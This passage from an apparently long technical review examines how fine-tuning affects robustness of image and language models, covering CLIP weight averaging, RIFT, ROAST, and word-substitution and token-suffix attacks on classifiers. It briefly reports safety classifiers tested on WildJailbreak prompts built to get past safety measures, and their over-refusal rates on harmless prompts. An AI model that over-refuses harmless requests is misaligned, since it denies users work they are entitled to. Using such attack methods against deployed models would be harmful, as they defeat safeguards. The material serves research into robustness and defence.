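with $\alpha=0.5$ as the default. Their main tests used CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without any fine-tuning by picking the best match among captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Accuracy in per cent was as follows, with the last column averaging five shifted versions of ImageNet:

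| CLIP model | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---:|---:|
| no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| head only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| average of the first and third | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was made from on both measures. This is surprising because averaging the parameters of two networks that started from different random values usually gives a network no better than chance. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from the base model and stays in a region where intermediate parameters also work well. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but did not explain why it happens. They had a fuller explanation for the simpler case where only the head differs, which makes averaging the weights the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that case, the base and fine-tuned models tended to make different mistakes. The base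 model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the better model's prediction tended to prevail on each.

Averaging a fully fine-tuned model with its starting point works only if the base model can already do the task. In the one-feature example, it would give $v\approx0.50$ and $b_1\approx1.13$, and both predictions would be far too low.

These results also show that distortion caused by a bad starting head can't be the only reason full fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's own working classifier rather than a random head, and that accuracy still fell by almost five points.

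The learning rate also affects performance on shifted data. Two runs on a smaller CLIP model, with rates of $3\cdot10^{-5}$ and $3\cdot10^{-6}$, differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer who chooses the learning rate using only data similar to the training set could lose those 8 points without noticing.

### Attacking 231 models while they train

Neither group tested whether fine-tuning affects resistance to attack. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured both resistance to attack and accuracy on shifted data at many points during training. They fine-tuned 231 image models with seven methods: full fine-tuning; head-only training; LoRA; BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output; Adapter and Compacter, which insert small trainable modules; and (IA)³, which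 rescales values inside the network. None of the training was adversarial. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range, an eighth of the limit in the CIFAR10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues.

On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, four of the methods (full fine-tuning, LoRA, BitFit and Adapter) reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end.

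The early rise in accuracy under attack is almost automatic, because a model with a random head starts out getting almost everything wrong, and accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. The later fall is more informative, since ordinary accuracy stayed high while accuracy under attack more than halved. The size of the fall depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable during the last two points of improvement in ordinary accuracy, but on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, it dropped sharply over the last ten points.

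Li and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack at every checkpoint and compared the methods by the area under each one's Pareto frontier. BitFit had the largest area on both CIFAR datasets (0.21 on CIFAR-10, where the mean of the seven methods was 0.12). Compacter had the largest on the other three, though on Caltech256 it only narrowly beat BitFit (0.34 to 0.33). They conclude that updating all the weights and updating only the head both balance accuracy and robustness poorly. Their results support this for head-only training on most datasets, but on Caltech256 full fine-tuning scored 0.26, ahead of LoRA (0.23) and Adapter (0.21).

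Their explanation extends the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. The more weak features a classifier can combine, the weaker each of them can be for the same accuracy, and the smaller the attack that overturns them. If the pretrained network uses $d$ weak features and fine-tuning adds $k$, they calculate that 99% accuracy requires a signal of at least

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

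in each feature. With $d$ = 10,000, adding another 10,000 lowers the required signal from 0.023 to 0.016. This holds if the added features are new ones with independent noise. In the classifier that Li and colleagues write down, however, fine-tuning adds weight to features that the pretrained network already uses. If it updates all of them, every weight doubles and no prediction changes, so the required signal doesn't fall. The formula illustrates a plausible mechanism but doesn't derive it from fine-tuning, and the experiments didn't identify which features the models came to rely on.

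### Why new data and attacks can have different effects

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data with the full DomainNet collection, which has six styles of image, from photographs to quick sketches. They trained on one style and tested on the other five. Accuracy on the new styles rose, then levelled off below ordinary accuracy. Both slipped slightly after training had converged, but neither collapsed as accuracy under attack did.

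A classifier that relies on many weak features can fail under attack yet stay accurate under a random shift, as the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows. An attacker defeats the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features by shifting them all by 0.06 in the same direction. If a new camera instead changed each feature by 0.06, up or down at random, the changes would nearly cancel. The average would move by about 0.0006, and accuracy would hardly change.

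A classifier can also resist attack but fail on new data. If it uses only the strong feature $x_1$, and $x_1$ matches the label only half the time in data from a new source, its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, although no attacker with the same budget could change its answer. The classifier that averages weak features would lose no accuracy on the same data. Real shifts lie between these extremes because they can change many features in the same direction, as when a new camera makes every image darker, and such changes don't cancel when averaged.

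Li and colleagues describe OOD performance as closely tracking accuracy during training. This doesn't imply that the method with the best ordinary accuracy will also be best on shifted data. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the last layer on familiar images, but less accurate on shifted ones.

The two studies also gave opposite results on which method is better. Li and colleagues averaged over the six training styles and found the highest accuracy on shifted images with full fine-tuning (73%) and the lowest with head-only training (61%). Kumar and colleagues, who trained on DomainNet's sketches, got 55.5% with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with head-only training. They used a smaller version of the dataset, with around 20,000 training images, and a different network with different pretraining. Any of these differences could explain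 the reversal. Larger training sets leave fewer directions uncovered, and Kumar and colleagues themselves showed that weaker pretrained features favour full fine-tuning. Neither study varied these factors separately on DomainNet, so the cause is unknown. Evidently, head-only training is not a safe default for shifted data, even on images.

### Does the same happen with text?

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also beat head-only training on familiar text data, in all four classification datasets tested. The gap was widest on SST-2, the film-review sentences that Kim and colleagues also used (94.2% against 87.9%), and narrowest on SUBJ (97.4% against 96.8%). Classifiers that a language model wrote for the same frozen network scored 95.3% on SST-2 and roughly equalled full fine-tuning on the other three datasets, so a better head can apparently recover the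 lost accuracy without changing the features. The comparison did not include shifted data.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tests classifiers that flag unsafe prompts on both familiar and shifted data. It compares small models, trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, with an eight-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. On familiar data, the fully fine-tuned classifier beat the prompted model by 7.8 points. On WildJailbreak, which includes prompts written to get past safety measures, every trained classifier did worse than the prompted model, by 8 to 23 points. On OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the prompted model flagged 2.65% of harmless prompts, and the trained classifiers with a new head flagged 10 to 23 times as many. Results on a third shifted dataset, ToxicChat, were mixed.

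The ranking on familiar data did not carry over. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the losses, because the prompted model was about twenty times larger, belonged to another family and may have seen the test data in pretraining. Repeating the training with different random seeds gives a cleaner comparison, since those runs differ only by chance. Between seeds, scores on familiar data varied by about 1.5 points, while over-refusal varied by 13 to 18 points. Accuracy on familiar data was little help in predicting which runs would refuse too much. Wortsman and colleagues had found it similarly uninformative when they varied the learning rate for image models.

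Across a wider range of models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data do tend to rise together. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from this finding, citing work from 2023, and removes the effect before comparing results on different shifted datasets. The method is to fine-tune a language model, record its scores at a series of checkpoints, and calculate how strongly its scores on two shifted datasets correlate after controlling for familiar accuracy. Without that correction, a correlation that only reflects how good the model is overall could be mistaken for evidence about robustness. Similarly, if a method improves accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, some of the OOD gain may have nothing to do with robustness to shifts. The task matters too, as the opposite results for classification and generation in Llama-2-7B showed.

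*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) is the closest test of head-first training on text. It used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, and 13 text classification datasets, four of them from the BOSS benchmark. Tomihari and Sato report that head-first training beat ordinary full fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data, and that it changed the model's features less. A separate comparison of fourteen fine-tuning methods, described later, also tests head-first training on adversarially attacked text.

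Tomihari and Sato add a second reason why it works. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the size of the head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) was 31 after head-only training and 0.78 after ordinary fine-tuning. With a large head, small changes in the features are enough to correct an error. In the one-feature example, raising a prediction by 0.1 requires changing the feature by 0.1 if $v=1$, but only by about 0.003 if $v=30$. They tested this by scaling the head up or down before full fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features.

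Large heads also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the worst gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points after head-first training and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the head's outputs by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively, without changing any predicted label.

LoRA has the same problem. Under simplifying assumptions that include a linear feature extractor and a single pass through the data, Tomihari and Sato prove that LoRA changes a model in much the same way as full fine-tuning, apart from a scaling factor. On RTE, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 units when starting from a random head and by 4.6 when the head was trained first.

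Researchers have also applied weight averaging to language models, though with a different goal. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes combining early and late checkpoints from SFT on mathematical reasoning. Late checkpoints are more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, while early ones give more varied answers. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, averaging raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. RL that started from the averaged model also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. Because these gains are in variety and later training, they don't establish that averaging protects a language model against shifted data as it protected CLIP.

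A chat model usually needs no new head, because it answers with its pretrained output layer. Kumar and colleagues' reason for training the head first therefore does not apply, because their theory assumes that the head starts with random weights. CLIP became less accurate on shifted images after fine-tuning from a head that already worked, which suggests that such models can still lose OOD generalisation.

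## Adversarial fine-tuning of BERT and the forgetting it causes

Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model easy to attack, and the usual defence is to fine-tune it on attacks as well. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that this makes a language model forget more of what it learned in pretraining than ordinary fine-tuning does. They worked with BERT, a 2018 model pretrained mainly to fill in missing words, and its successor RoBERTa. Their remedy, robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT), adds a term to the loss that rewards a model for keeping its pretrained features.

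### Attacks that swap words

A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. Dong and colleagues mostly used IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. An average review has about $6^{108}$ possible versions, or roughly $10^{84}$, so an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them. The PWWS attack chooses which words to replace by estimating how much each one affects the prediction. The Genetic attack keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and, for up to 40 rounds, makes new ones from those that come closest to fooling the classifier.

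Searches like these are too slow to repeat throughout training. Dong and colleagues instead replace each word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of its permitted substitutes, then adjust the weights to change the model's prediction as much as possible.

Other researchers work on certified defences, which prove that no permitted substitution in a given text can change the model's answer. *S-GBT* (2026) is a recent attempt.

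### Why training on attacks might cause more forgetting

Dong and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial fine-tuning causes forgetting. Altered inputs differ from the pretraining data, so a model that has to handle them ends up further from its pretrained weights. Adversarial fine-tuning also takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model keeps moving away from those weights as it trains.

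They measured this movement on IMDB as the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and was larger at the end of training when the loss emphasised robustness more.

They also argue that forgetting does more harm in adversarial training, which tends to overfit. General features from pretraining should help a model resist attacks on texts it has not seen. If so, there is no trade-off between retention and robustness, and a model that forgets less should also resist attacks better.

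Dong and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that altered inputs differ from the pretraining data, but they did not measure this for synonym swaps. The claim is more convincing for the averaged embeddings used in training than for the synonym swaps used in attacks. No text produces an embedding halfway between "good" and "fine", but a review with "film" changed to "movie" is still ordinary English.

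### The three terms of the RIFT loss

Write $x$ for the original text, $\hat x$ for the altered one, $y$ for the label and $q$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives. RIFT minimises the average of

$$\underbrace{-\log q(y\mid x)}_{\text{task}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)}_{\text{consistency}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{L_{\text{info}}}_{\text{retention}}$$

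The task term is the ordinary classification loss on the original text. The consistency term is a divergence that penalises changes in the model's prediction when the text changes, and its first argument is the prediction on the original text. Without the retention term, the objective is the one Dong and colleagues use for their adversarial fine-tuning baseline.

The consistency term has a lot of influence on IMDB, where $\beta=10$. Suppose a model assigns the correct label a probability of 90% on the original review and 60% on the altered one. The task term is 0.11 and the consistency term is 0.23, or 2.3 after multiplying by $\beta$. If the model assigned 60% on both, the task term would rise to 0.51 and the consistency term would fall to zero. The total would fall from 2.4 to 0.5, so training favours a less confident model over one whose probabilities change when the review is altered.

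The retention term compares the model with a frozen copy of the base model. Take $N$ reviews with the same label. Let $b_i$ be the base model's features for the $i$-th original review, and $a_i$ the fine-tuned model's features for the altered version. Apart from a constant, the term is the average of $-\log P_i$ over the $N$ reviews, with

$$P_i=\frac{\exp m(a_i,b_i)}{\exp m(a_i,b_1)+\dots+\exp m(a_i,b_N)}$$

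where $m$ scores how well two sets of features match. $P_i$ is the probability of picking the right original out of $N$, given the features of the altered review.

The score $m$ is five times the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, after small trained networks have transformed each set. With four reviews that match equally well, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the similarity is 1 for the right pair and 0 for the others, the probability rises to 98% and the loss falls to 0.02. The fine-tuned features can therefore change a good deal, as long as they carry enough information to identify the review.

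Dong and colleagues compare only reviews with the same label because the retention term also pushes the features of different reviews apart. Doing this across the whole dataset could interfere with the task term, which trains the model to sort reviews into two groups. A version that ignored labels scored 0.7 to 2.2 points lower under attack. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, this version did worse than using no retention term in three of the four comparisons.

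### A gain under attack and a loss without one

Dong and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 test reviews. The results on IMDB, in per cent, were:

| Model and training | Unaltered reviews | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| BERT, adversarial | 74.6 or 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| BERT, RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
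| RoBERTa, adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial fine-tuning. Under the Genetic attack it adds 37 points for BERT and 28 for RoBERTa, while the retention term adds a further 2.4 and 3.2. On SNLI the retention term adds between 0.9 and 1.8 points. Its gains are small but consistent across both models, datasets and attacks. RIFT doesn't improve every kind of robustness, since it scored about two points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data in the sentiment experiments of Kim and colleagues described earlier.

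The drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews is much larger than the benefit of the retention term. BERT scores 14.8 points lower on these reviews with RIFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, and RoBERTa scores 10.7 points lower. If attacked and unattacked reviews are otherwise alike, BERT makes fewer errors overall with RIFT only if the Genetic attack has altered more than about 27% of the reviews it receives. The drops on SNLI are smaller, at 8.7 points for BERT and 3.4 for RoBERTa.

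Dong and colleagues give two figures, 74.6% and 78.1%, for the accuracy of adversarially fine-tuned BERT on unaltered reviews. The lower figure is slightly below the same model's accuracy under the Genetic attack, which is impossible if both were measured on the same reviews. The retention term improves accuracy on unaltered reviews by 3.7 points over the lower figure, but by only 0.2 points over the higher one.

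They also varied the weight $\alpha$ of the retention term for BERT on IMDB:

| Accuracy (%) | $\alpha$ = 0 | $\alpha$ = 0.05 | $\alpha$ = 0.10 | $\alpha$ = 0.30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered reviews | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Under Genetic | 74.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Under PWWS | 68.3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

Too much retention hurts, though even the largest weight is better than none. Dong and colleagues attribute this to training neglecting the task when $\alpha$ is large. The results don't fit this explanation well, because accuracy on unaltered reviews stays the same as $\alpha$ rises from 0.10 to 0.30, while accuracy under attack falls. On SNLI, raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 1.0 increased accuracy on unaltered text from 80.4% to 80.6%, while accuracy under PWWS fell from 74.3% to 73.2%. If these differences are more than noise, keeping too many old features makes it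 harder for a model to learn to resist attacks, but not to learn the task.

### Was it forgetting?

Dong and colleagues inferred forgetting from the distance between weights and from the benefit of the retention term. They did not test BERT on other tasks before and after adversarial fine-tuning, so they did not measure retention.

Distance between weights is a poor substitute, as they acknowledge. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two numbers, both equal to 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 moves the weights but leaves every output the same. Outputs can also change while the pretrained weights stay frozen, as with LoRA or adapters. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, by Han, Pang and Wu, proposed adapters as a defence against attacks and unstable training. Later work on forgetting therefore often measures the KL divergence between the models'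 outputs.

The experiments also give a reason to doubt that distance from the pretrained weights itself reduces robustness. Dong and colleagues added a penalty on this distance to adversarial fine-tuning. If distance were harmful, the penalty should have made the model more robust, but accuracy under attack fell in six of eight comparisons. Mixout, which replaces randomly chosen weights with their pretrained values during training, helped in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other, but it never gained more than 0.7 points.

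RIFT's gains are better evidence that pretrained features are useful, but its retention term ties the fine-tuned model to the base model and also ties the features of an altered review to those of the original. The second effect could improve robustness even if nothing had been forgotten. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the same term but using the fine-tuned model's own features of the original review as the target. If this improved robustness as much, the base model would not be the source of the gain.

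Even a perfect score on the retention term would guarantee little retained knowledge. Dong and colleagues trained on 32 IMDB reviews at a time, and picking one item out of 32 takes five bits of information. A perfect score would therefore guarantee only five bits of shared information between the two models' features, although they may share more.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews has other possible causes. A heavy consistency term favours predictions that change little, and Dong and colleagues chose both $\beta$ and the stopping point for the best accuracy under attack. This could lower accuracy on unaltered reviews even if the model retained everything from pretraining.

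Dong and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean that fine-tuning makes less use of pretrained features that would help with the new task. They write that they are not concerned with the model's original ability to predict words. In research on larger models, the term usually means a loss of other abilities. For example, *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) cites fine-tuned models that did worse than their base models on several tasks, and models whose general performance fell after they were trained as agents. Testing BERT for this kind of loss would involve freezing the adversarially fine-tuned network, training new heads for unrelated tasks and comparing the scores with those from the base model.

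### Altering words or altering embeddings

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared ways of generating the altered inputs. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from either IMDB or MR and tested it on Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution data. Three of their methods trained on texts with substituted words. Two others shifted the embeddings slightly in the direction that did the most harm; one of these trained the model to give the correct label anyway, and the other to keep its prediction unchanged. They also tried back-translation, which involves no attack and adds copies of the training texts that a program has translated into another language and back.

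All figures below are percentages. The attack success rates are averages over four word-substitution attacks, and the row for substituted words gives the range over the three methods.

| Training on IMDB | Attack success | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ordinary | 63.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| substituted words | 49.2–59.5 | 92.6–92.7 | 89.2–90.0 |
| embeddings, correct label | 66.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
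| embeddings, unchanged prediction | 71.4 | 93.2 | 92.1 |
| back-translation | 41.6 | 93.4 | 91.5 |

Training on substituted words made BERT harder to attack but less accurate on both familiar and shifted reviews. After training on MR, these models scored 3.4 to 6.7 points lower on Yelp than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Training on altered embeddings with the correct label improved accuracy on familiar and shifted data for both training sets, but gave little protection against attacks. On IMDB, it cut the success rate of A2T attacks from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised that of TextFooler attacks from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace, so training against gradient-based changes to embeddings may help specifically against it.

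Altinisik and colleagues conclude that altering embeddings gives the best generalisation. Their results support this for only one of the two methods; the other, which kept predictions unchanged, lost five points on Yelp after training on MR. The gains also may not depend on the changes being adversarial, since *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* cites studies in which random changes to the embeddings improved scores by about as much.

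The back-translation results are the strongest evidence against a necessary trade-off. Back-translation gave the lowest attack success rate on IMDB with almost no loss of accuracy. On MR it defended against attacks about as well as word substitution (56.5%, compared with 56.1% to 57.2%), and on Yelp it was slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that translation usually preserves meaning because it takes account of the whole text, whereas substitution programs choose words more locally and sometimes change the meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels. If so, some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from bad training examples rather than forgetting. However, they do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so differences of less than a point may be chance.

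None of these models lost close to the 15 points that Dong and colleagues report for BERT, but they remained much easier to attack. The two studies used different attacks and strengths of training, so the difference in points lost partly reflects each study's target for robustness.

Their computing times also differed. On IMDB, ordinary fine-tuning took Altinisik and colleagues 79 minutes, and altering embeddings took about twice as long. Substituting words took around 20 times as long, because each example needs its own search. A developer with limited computing time might therefore choose to alter embeddings, even though this protects less against substituted words.

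### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained classifiers based on Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion. BERT-base, by comparison, has about 0.1 billion. The researchers first fine-tuned each model normally, then trained it adversarially in rounds. In each round they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data.

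On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round took much more.

Size is only one possible reason why these models avoided the large loss that BERT suffered. Howe and colleagues' attacks add a string of tokens to a text without changing its original words, so a classifier can learn to ignore the string without losing any evidence about the label. A synonym attack replaces some of the words that provide this evidence, so resisting it may mean relying less on words that help with ordinary reviews. Five rounds of training also use only 5,000 examples, far fewer than Dong and colleagues used in 20 passes through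 the dataset. If long training causes forgetting, as they argue, shorter training should cause less. Accuracy on the trained task can't show whether it did, because it doesn't measure retention.

The resistance also depended on where the attack added its tokens. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers on attacks that add tokens at the end of a text. When the tokens were instead inserted 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning.

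## Fourteen fine-tuning methods scored on several kinds of robustness

Dong and colleagues measured RIFT's accuracy with and without attacks. Kim and colleagues also tested on shifted data, and compared fourteen ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large. They ran each method with three random seeds on two training sets, SST-2 (film-review sentences) and MNLI (sentence pairs labelled, as in SNLI, by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither).

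The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each SST-2 figure is an average over five test sets. For MNLI, the figures for shifted data are averages over seven test sets, and the adversarial figures are averages over nine.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary fine-tuning | SST-2, shifted | SST-2, adversarial | MNLI, shifted | MNLI, adversarial |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | nothing | 91.79 | 66.30 | 64.31 | 48.60 |
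| WordDrop | deletes random words | 89.95 | 69.46 | 63.20 | 52.45 |
| R-Drop | switches off random parts of the network | 91.75 | 69.00 | 62.74 | 51.24 |
| HiddenCut | deletes stretches of internal features | 91.14 | 70.32 | 63.84 | 50.43 |
| AdvWeight | adversarial changes to the weights | 91.92 | 65.47 | 62.87 | 48.00 |
| AdvEmbed | one-step adversarial changes to the embeddings | 91.75 | 69.90 | 64.23 | 50.20 |
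| FreeLB | the same in several steps | 91.94 | 70.06 | 64.94 | 49.48 |
| SMART | adversarial embeddings and a penalty on abrupt updates | 91.49 | 70.09 | 63.27 | 52.27 |
| RIFT | adversarial training and a retention term | 89.55 | 70.67 | 62.33 | 53.26 |
| Child-tuning | updates only a fixed subset of the weights | 91.75 | 69.54 | 64.09 | 46.48 |
| R3F | penalises sensitivity to random noise | 91.79 | 69.13 | 63.54 | 50.29 |
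| Weight consolidation | penalises distance from the pretrained weights | 92.15 | 70.86 | 65.04 | 49.00 |
| Head first | trains the last layer, then everything | 91.85 | 72.48 | 64.70 | 48.82 |
| ROAST | adversarial embeddings and selective updates | 92.38 | 72.57 | 63.95 | 51.33 |

### Where RIFT gains and where it loses

RIFT shows the conflict most clearly. On SST-2, as already described, it raised accuracy on adversarial data and lowered it on shifted data. It did the same on MNLI, where adversarial accuracy rose from 48.6% to 53.3% and shifted accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.3%. Both drops in shifted accuracy are much larger than the variation between seeds.

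Almost all of RIFT's gain on SST-2 comes from one of the five adversarial sets. Kim and colleagues made that set by running TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, against a RoBERTa model with ordinary fine-tuning, so its texts were chosen to fool models like the baseline. RIFT raised accuracy on it from 45.9% to 67.4%. Its average gain over the other four sets was 0.1 points, and it lost 3.8 points on one of them, the first round of DynaSent. WordDrop gained 14.6 points on the same TextFooler set without seeing any attacks in training, so some of RIFT's gain there probably comes from being a different model from the one attacked. On MNLI, the four TextFooler sets account for over nine-tenths of RIFT's gain.

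The losses are just as uneven. More than half of the SST-2 loss comes from 359 lines of poetry, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.8%. The next largest loss is on IMDB reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse their sentiment. RIFT lost 2.5 points on these but only 0.7 on ordinary IMDB reviews, and WordDrop lost 2.7 and 0.3. This may be because a model that has learned to ignore small changes in wording misses the few words that turn a good review into a bad one.

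On MNLI, about 60% of the loss comes from HANS, a dataset that pairs sentences sharing most of their words to test whether models treat that overlap as proof that one follows from the other. RIFT lost 8.5 points on HANS, but WordDrop gained a point, so ignoring small changes can't be the whole explanation.

### Staying close to the pretrained weights

Two methods without adversarial training did better than RIFT on both SST-2 measures. Weight consolidation, which penalises distance from the pretrained weights, scored 92.2% on shifted data and 70.9% on adversarial data. Training the last layer first, which leaves less error for the later full fine-tuning to correct, scored 91.9% and 72.5%. Their improvements on shifted data are too small to mean much, but they gained 4.6 and 6.2 points on adversarial data. These gains also depend less than RIFT's on the TextFooler set built from RoBERTa. Without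 it, they are still 3.3 and 4.7 points.

Adversarial training can also avoid the loss of accuracy on shifted data. FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that takes ten attack steps, scored 72.5% on adversarial SST-2 data and kept its accuracy on shifted data at 91.8%.

There is stronger evidence of a trade-off on MNLI than on SST-2. Weight consolidation and head-first training gained less than a point in either shifted or adversarial accuracy on MNLI, which could be chance. Across the fourteen methods, the correlation between the two measures is about zero on SST-2 but −0.55 on MNLI. ROAST scores best on both measures on SST-2, so it alone forms the Pareto frontier. On MNLI, seven methods are on the frontier, with weight consolidation at one end and RIFT at the other.

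Kim and colleagues also combined weight consolidation with adversarial embeddings. On MNLI this combination scored 65.2% on shifted data and 51.0% on adversarial data, beating ordinary fine-tuning and three of the seven frontier methods on both. It fell short of RIFT's 53.3% on adversarial data, so some conflict between the two kinds of robustness remains among the methods tried.

This result conflicts with Dong and colleagues' finding that penalising distance from the pretrained weights usually made adversarially trained models easier to attack. In Kim and colleagues' newer experiments, adding weight consolidation to adversarial embeddings raised adversarial accuracy by 1.6 points on SST-2 and 0.8 on MNLI. Dong and colleagues attacked each model directly, whereas Kim and colleagues tested every model on the same texts and used a penalty whose strength changes during training. Either difference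 could explain the conflict.

### How ROAST chooses what to update

ROAST trains on attacks but lets only some of the parameters change at any one time:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input's embeddings, and move the embeddings one step in the direction that raises the loss. ROAST scales the step so that the largest change to any number is 0.1.
2. Add the loss on the original input, the loss on the altered input, and a penalty on the KL divergence between the two predictions, taken in both directions.
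3. Square the gradient of this total with respect to each parameter, and sum the squares over one pass through the training data. Parameters with large sums affect the loss most, so ROAST treats them as important to the task.
4. Rank the parameters from $r=0$ (least important) to $r=1$ (most important), and give each a probability of being updated,
$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(r-\alpha)}}$$
5. Use these probabilities to draw a random mask for the next pass through the data. The mask freezes every parameter that it doesn't select.

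The constant $\alpha$ sets roughly how much of the network stays frozen, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the cut-off is. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=10$, the most important parameter has an 88% chance of being updated, one ranked at 0.8 has a 12% chance and one in the middle of the ranking has a 0.03% chance. About 11% of all parameters can change in each pass. Kim and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, but that version would make the least important parameters the most likely to be updated, the opposite of what they describe.

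ROAST can also divide each selected gradient by $p$, so that a parameter with a 12% chance of selection gets a gradient about eight times as large when it is selected. Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as without a mask. This suggests that the model can still learn the task, but it doesn't explain why a mask should preserve pretrained knowledge, since the average update is no smaller. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. Leaving out the division sometimes worked better in the experiments.

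### Does it matter which parameters change?

ROAST's advantage on SST-2 comes from both of its parts, as this comparison shows:

| Training on SST-2 | Shifted | Adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|
| ordinary | 91.79 | 66.30 |
| adversarial embeddings, all parameters | 91.75 | 69.90 |
| no attacks, most important parameters only | 91.99 | 70.25 |
| adversarial embeddings, most important parameters only | 91.88 | 72.01 |
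| ROAST | 92.38 | 72.57 |
| ROAST, ignoring importance | 92.25 | 72.68 |
| ROAST, favouring the least important parameters | 91.97 | 71.45 |

Freezing most of the network improved adversarial accuracy as much as adversarial training did, and combining the two improved it more than either alone. But a mask that ignored parameter importance worked as well as ROAST's on these two measures. Limiting how many parameters are trained therefore seems to matter more than ranking them by importance, although favouring the least important ones gave slightly worse results.

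Kim and colleagues compared the features of the fine-tuned and pretrained models and found that stronger adversarial training moved the features further from the pretrained ones, while ROAST kept them closer. This supports Dong and colleagues' claim that adversarial fine-tuning moves a model away from its pretrained state. It doesn't show that the model lost knowledge, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure retention on other tasks, and a model could score well on every column of the fourteen-method table after losing most of its other abilities.

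Selective updating also does not always improve accuracy on shifted data for the trained task. On MNLI, ROAST scores 63.95% on shifted data, compared with 64.31% for ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is within the variation between seeds, but ROAST ranks only seventh of the fourteen methods on this measure. When Kim and colleagues applied ROAST to six models of similar size on both tasks, adversarial accuracy rose in all twelve cases, but shifted accuracy fell in five, by up to 1.4 points.

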